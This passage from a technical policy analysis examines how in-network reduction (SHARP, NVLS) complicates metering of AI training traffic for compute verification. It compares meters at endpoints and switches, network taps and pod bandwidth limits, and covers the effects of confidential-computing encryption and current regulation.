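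The error could also let a false declaration pass. None of the jurisdictions that Ansari reviews has an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report, and a traffic count could be one. A developer who trained 8 billion parameters with NVLS and declared 5.1 billion would pass an NVLink check that assumes rings. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes an alternative, a hardware-based estimate calculated from the chips and their running time, which doesn't depend on what the switches did.

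A check of hardware utilization might not catch an understated model size either. If 1,024 H100s trained the actual model on 3 trillion tokens in 4.1 days, they ran at about 40% of their peak speed. The smaller declared model would imply 26%, which is low but believable for a badly tuned job. Low-precision communication could mislead the inspector by about as much as offload, because sending gradients in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly halves the payload for the same number of parameters.

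## Endpoints, switches or both: the arguments about where to put meters

To correct a byte count, an inspector needs a trustworthy count and has to know where the adding took place. The obvious sources are the accelerator's own ports for the count and the switch for information about the adding. O'Gara and colleagues add a third candidate, the management software that operators already run, and leave open whether chips, switches or software should do the monitoring. They think software may be easiest if the operator is friendly. An inspector could, for example, use NCCL's logs to determine how to correct a count. But they doubt that a regulator could secure such software against tampering or adapt it to every mix of suppliers and network layouts. The arguments below therefore concern hardware.

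### Meters at the endpoints

An accelerator can exchange data only through its own ports, so meters there cover all of its link traffic. This is true of any supplier's network, including Google's TPU torus. However, the traffic is hard to sort. Data bound for the network card often leaves a GPU over PCIe, which also carries model weights at start-up and inputs from the server's processor. An on-chip PCIe counter would count all of this together. A meter on the network card would isolate the traffic between servers but would not cover NVLink. Endpoint metering therefore needs either two devices per accelerator or one meter that can separate kinds of PCIe traffic.

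Supporters can also argue that offload distorts the count only by a bounded factor. For ordinary all-reduces, the factor is below two, and an inspector who knows the group size can keep the error under a third. But the bound depends on the hardware, and a switch like SCIN would raise it to about 3.4 for eight GPUs.

Another argument is that a chip can sign its own readings. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security module that holds a private key and signs each measurement, so that anyone with the matching public key can check which chip produced it. The circuits would be small. Ansari's design for metering computation spreads 10,000 security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Protecting the key is harder, because the chip's owner may be the attacker, and most chip security assumes that the owner wants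 the protection.

Endpoint counts don't show which accelerators belong to the same group, and this is a larger problem than the factor of two. Suppose the network cards of 1,024 accelerators, in 128 servers, each send 2 GB per step through SHARP. The accelerators could be training one model together, or eight models on 16 servers each. Every card would show the same count in both cases, because a SHARP endpoint sends M whatever the group size. The computation behind each model, however, would differ by a factor of eight.

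O'Gara and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. A chip could then report its partners as well as its byte counts. In-network reduction weakens this idea, because in a SHARP all-reduce each accelerator exchanges gradients only with its leaf switch. A ring is only slightly better, since each accelerator has two partners whatever the group size. To work out which chips form a group, an inspector would have to combine the partner lists of all the chips and, with offload, those of the switches too.

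### Meters in the switches

A switch that adds arrays handles the two quantities missing from an endpoint count, the payload and the group size. But its reduction counters cover only the arrays it adds, so switch meters are most useful on clusters that offload much of their reduction to switches. A regulator can't assume that a given cluster does this.

The switch also handles reductions in fragments. Jiang and colleagues describe NVSwitch as passively processing the GPUs' small requests. Nothing marks those requests as parts of one all-reduce, so a meter could total the sums but not list the operations. SHARP is better in this respect because its messages include the number format and element count. But in a tree of InfiniBand switches, each switch handles only part of the group. O'Gara and colleagues note that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly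 connected to them. In the earlier example of eight servers, the upper switch exchanges data only with two leaf switches, not with any server.

Another argument for switch meters is that there are fewer switches than accelerators, though the ratio depends on the network. For example, 10,368 GPUs in racks of 72, each with its own network card, can be connected by two layers of 144-port InfiniBand switches. This takes 144 leaf switches and 72 upper ones, or one switch for every 48 GPUs. Each rack also contains 18 NVSwitch chips, or one for every four GPUs, which adds 2,592 and brings the total to 2,808, about a quarter of the number of GPUs. The advantage is therefore large in the InfiniBand network and modest inside racks.

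Some traffic never reaches a switch, including traffic between neighbouring TPUs and some traffic inside servers. Suppliers also differ in what their switches add, so a rule based on Nvidia's counter fields would mean little on the HPE Slingshot systems that Ericson describes. O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting any mechanism too closely to today's most common chips. They also ask how a regulator could enforce limits through network equipment without disturbing other users. That question applies directly to SHARP, because scientific simulations used it before AI training did.

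### Meters at both

An inspector needs both kinds of meter to find missing reports and also work out the payload. If eight GPUs each send 18 GB through NVSwitch, the switch's ports should take in 144 GB. If the GPUs' signed reports add up to only 126 GB, one GPU is missing from them. The switch's reduction counters can then supply the factor for converting the bytes to payload.

The comparison requires the meters to count the same thing over the same period. In the NVLS test on B200s described earlier, each GPU sent 539 GB per second, so reading one meter a second late would add 539 GB to its total. The meters would need synchronised clocks, or would all have to record a value at an agreed point in the job.

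A cross-check also works only to the extent that its two readings are independent. Nvidia makes the GPUs, the NVLink and InfiniBand switches, many of the network cards and the software that reads their counters, so a design flaw or a compromised update could affect both readings in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) aims for "largely independent" layers of verification for this reason. It lists on-chip security features, taps on network links, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A power meter from another manufacturer might be a better check on a GPU's counter than a second counter from Nvidia.

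Whether a second meter adds hardware that must be trusted depends on how it is used. If the switch's reading only checks the endpoint's, a false total goes unnoticed only when both are wrong. If the switch's reading also supplies the conversion factor, one false reading is enough to distort the result. In the example of 18 GB sent over NVLink, a switch that wrongly reported no reductions would lower the estimated payload from 16 GB to 10.3 GB.

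Cost grows with the number of meters, and false alarms may matter more than the price of the parts. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a small rate of false alerts per chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands. As an illustration, suppose each meter raises one false alarm every ten years. For the 10,368 GPUs above, that gives:

| Where the meters are | Number of meters | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
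| Accelerators | 10,368 | 2.8 |
| Switches | 2,808 | 0.8 |
| Both | 13,176 | 3.6 |

Metering both endpoints and switches would disclose disproportionately more about a developer's work than metering endpoints alone. An accelerator with a secure meter could compare its count with a limit and release only a signed yes or no. Comparing endpoints with switches requires collecting raw readings from thousands of devices in one place, and together those readings indicate the size of the model and how the developer divided the work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks of such information, or even the fear of them, could push competing developers to move faster. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for reading private communications. It was not widely adopted, partly because of privacy concerns. One safeguard they propose is to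 monitor only the highest-risk hardware, which would exempt the great majority of chips.

The case for metering both endpoints and switches is strongest where a regulator has to detect missing accelerators or estimate the size of a heavily offloaded job. If the regulator only has to check whether a model stays below a limit, endpoint meters are enough, because the bytes an accelerator sends set an upper bound on its payload.

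### Taps and limits between pods

A meter can also sit on the connection between chips. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, separate devices that would intercept the data in transit and check it against the developer's account of the job. They consider taps easier to add to existing hardware than on-chip features, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Links between servers are physically easier to tap because they run through cables that an inspector can reach, while NVLink inside a server runs mostly along circuit boards.

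In-network reduction changes what such a tap collects. In a ring, a verifier with taps on every link can follow a partial sum from one accelerator to the next. With offload, the switch takes in N arrays and sends out one total, so the verifier needs all N arrays to check that total. The verifier has less data to store, about half as much as in a ring when the group is large. The check can be exact if the switch always adds in the same order, as Mellanox designed its first SHARP switches to do.

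Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place their taps at the edge of the data centre. Their device computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of everything that enters or leaves. A verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it against the declared work. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The design needs no processor that both sides trust, and passive optical splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

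All-reduces inside the building never reach the outside links where these taps sit, so offload doesn't affect the taps unless a training run spans several sites. The taps don't directly detect a hidden job, but they make it difficult to get the results out. Taps on the internal network would capture the arrays themselves, but Cankaya and colleagues leave those to later work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would restrict traffic instead of counting it. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only enough external bandwidth for inference tokens, so the chips cannot efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the chips, but no access to the developer's code. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar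 "fixed set" of chips.

A rough calculation shows why offload matters little to such a limit. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), eight B200s served a 229-billion-parameter model at about 6,000 tokens per second. A pod of sixteen such servers, or 128 chips, would produce about 97,000 tokens per second. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each streamed token at about 200 bytes, so the pod needs roughly 19 MB per second. If many pods summed their 16 GB gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model, each would send about 16 GB per step with a summing switch between them, which would take 14 minutes at that rate. With a ring, each would send nearly 32 GB, which would take 28 minutes. An ordinary training step takes seconds, so training would be impractical either way. A trillion-parameter model would need 29 hours per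 step even with offload.

The limit is less effective against training methods that communicate rarely or compress their traffic heavily. O'Gara and colleagues expect progress in decentralised training to make limits on cluster size harder to enforce. That progress could reduce traffic by much more than the factor of two that in-network reduction provides.

These proposals seem to have developed without in-network reduction in mind. O'Gara and colleagues do not mention it when they discuss cluster configuration, though they name NCCL and UFM, two of the programs that manage in-network reduction. The summaries by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart also leave it out, as does Cankaya and colleagues' account of where their taps go. The omission is harmless for outside taps and pod limits. It matters more for proposals that rely on traffic between individual chips, and most for those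 that would encrypt that traffic.

### Encryption and in-network reduction

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a high-performance AI chip. A regulator could then limit the size of a cluster by controlling which chips receive the keys, and the encryption would also protect models from theft. But an ordinary switch can't add encrypted numbers, so it couldn't perform reductions on this traffic.

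Nvidia's GPUs use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that combines each block of data with a secret stream of bits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that it combines them by exclusive-or, which flips a bit of the data wherever the secret bit is 1. Suppose accelerator A encrypts 3 with the secret 6, which gives 5, and B encrypts 5 with the secret 9, which gives 12. A switch that added the encrypted numbers would get 17. The correct sum is 8, but undoing both exclusive-ors on 17 gives 30, and subtracting both secrets gives 2. AES-GCM also attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the data, so the receiver would reject the switch's total.

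One solution is to stop offloading reductions to the switch, as Nvidia's confidential computing currently does in the modes with published details. Confidential computing isolates a customer's programs and data in hardware so that the machine's operator can't read them. *ParallelKittens* (2025) explains that NVLS depends on multicast objects because programs issue reductions to these objects' addresses. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists the calls that create and manage multicast objects as unsupported in both modes it covers, one for a single GPU and one for eight Hopper GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode also blocks multicast on the newer B200.

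| Confidential mode | GPUs | NVLink traffic | NVLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | None | Unavailable |
| Hopper, several GPUs | 8 | Unencrypted | Unavailable |
| Blackwell, several GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Unavailable on the B200 |

The Hopper row shows that encryption can't be the only reason. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, confirm that NVLink traffic is unencrypted in that mode, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) attributes this to performance. NVSwitch could read the data there, yet NVIDIA doesn't support multicast. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends confidential computing to the Rubin generation, but it is unclear whether NVLS works with it.

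In an all-reduce across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 56% more bytes using a ring than using NVLS. Encryption also slows the links. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured NCCL's all-reduce at 185 GB/s without confidential mode and 156 GB/s with it. They report a loss of about 10%, but these figures show a 16% drop. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower in confidential mode. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication, but some of it may come from losing NVLS.

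Inference slows down less. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, confidential mode cut throughput on a B300 server by 1.0 to 7.5%. The baseline ran without the serving program's symmetric-memory option, one of the routes to NVLS, so the comparison may leave out some of the throughput lost when NVLS is unavailable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* had estimated, by counting arithmetic operations, that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. The slowdown measured in training is several times larger.

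The second solution is to give the switch the encryption keys, so that it can decrypt each array, add them and encrypt the total for each recipient. Every port would need encryption circuits. *Technical Options* notes that network cards already encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, but a B200's NVLink carries nine times that in each direction. The switch would also hold every accelerator's gradients in readable form, so the model's owner would want proof of what firmware the switch runs. Confidential computing provides such proof through attestation, in which a device signs a description of its own state. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, find that attestation on the B300 lets a customer verify the processor and the GPUs, but not yet the program that configures the NVLink switches or the routing tables inside them.

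A third possibility is a cipher that allows addition. Instead of using exclusive-or, A could add a secret 6 to its 3 and send 9, while B adds a secret 9 to its 5 and sends 14. The switch adds these to get 23, and any accelerator that has the secrets' total, 15, can subtract it to recover 8. If the secrets are large and random, and the addition wraps around at a fixed maximum, the switch cannot infer anything about the individual values.

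This works for whole numbers, but gradients are usually floating-point numbers, whose rounding would spoil the subtraction. Accelerators would have to convert them to whole numbers first. Summing 128 servers' values can take seven extra bits, which leaves nine bits per value in a 16-bit format. A 32-bit format has enough room but doubles the payload, so each server would send 2M, compared with 1.98M for a ring of 16-bit values, and the saving would disappear. Unlike AES-GCM, simple addition also doesn't reveal whether a switch has altered the total. A switch could still count the elements and contributors without reading the data, so its reduction counters would keep working.

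Encryption that shuts off NVLS has a useful side effect for a regulator. If an inspector can confirm that confidential mode was on, the GPUs must have done the adding on NVLink, and the ring's factor gives the right average for an efficient, uncompressed all-reduce. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an outsider could use them to infer what a program is doing. That probably includes the traffic counters an inspector would want, so a secure meter would have to be separate from them and release less detail.

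Nvidia's confidential modes also address a different threat. They protect a customer from the operator of a data centre, and Nertney and Mandakolathur class sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. An inspector, however, may face an owner who has the hardware for years. The modes don't yet suit the largest training runs either, because Nvidia doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA in the modes its guide covers. Large clusters rely on this feature, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly, for traffic between servers. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured training across several servers, so the effect on SHARP is unknown.

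### What the law requires

None of the rules that Ansari reviewed in April 2026 requires a traffic meter on an accelerator or in a switch. The EU's AI Act relies on training compute that developers report themselves, as did US Executive Order 14110, which a new order revoked in January 2025. The UK tests models by agreement with their developers. US export controls set performance thresholds for chips but include no technical means of checking how buyers use the chips. Proposals for international treaties assume on-chip metering, which Ansari considers one of the least mature mechanisms. Later bills and laws could differ.

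The revoked order's threshold of 100 gigabits per second would not have needed a correction for offload, because it applied to the capacity of a cluster's network. In-network reduction lowers the traffic on a link but not its capacity.

The data that cloud companies collect for billing and maintenance is the closest thing to a meter in current use. According to Ansari, it includes chip-hours, network layout and bandwidth use, and regulators could draw on it now, though only for one provider at a time and not for developers with their own data centres. Classifiers using such data, including network bandwidth, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though no one has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. All-reduce traffic on a cluster using SHARP could be about half that on a cluster using rings, so developers would need to train a classifier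 on examples of both.
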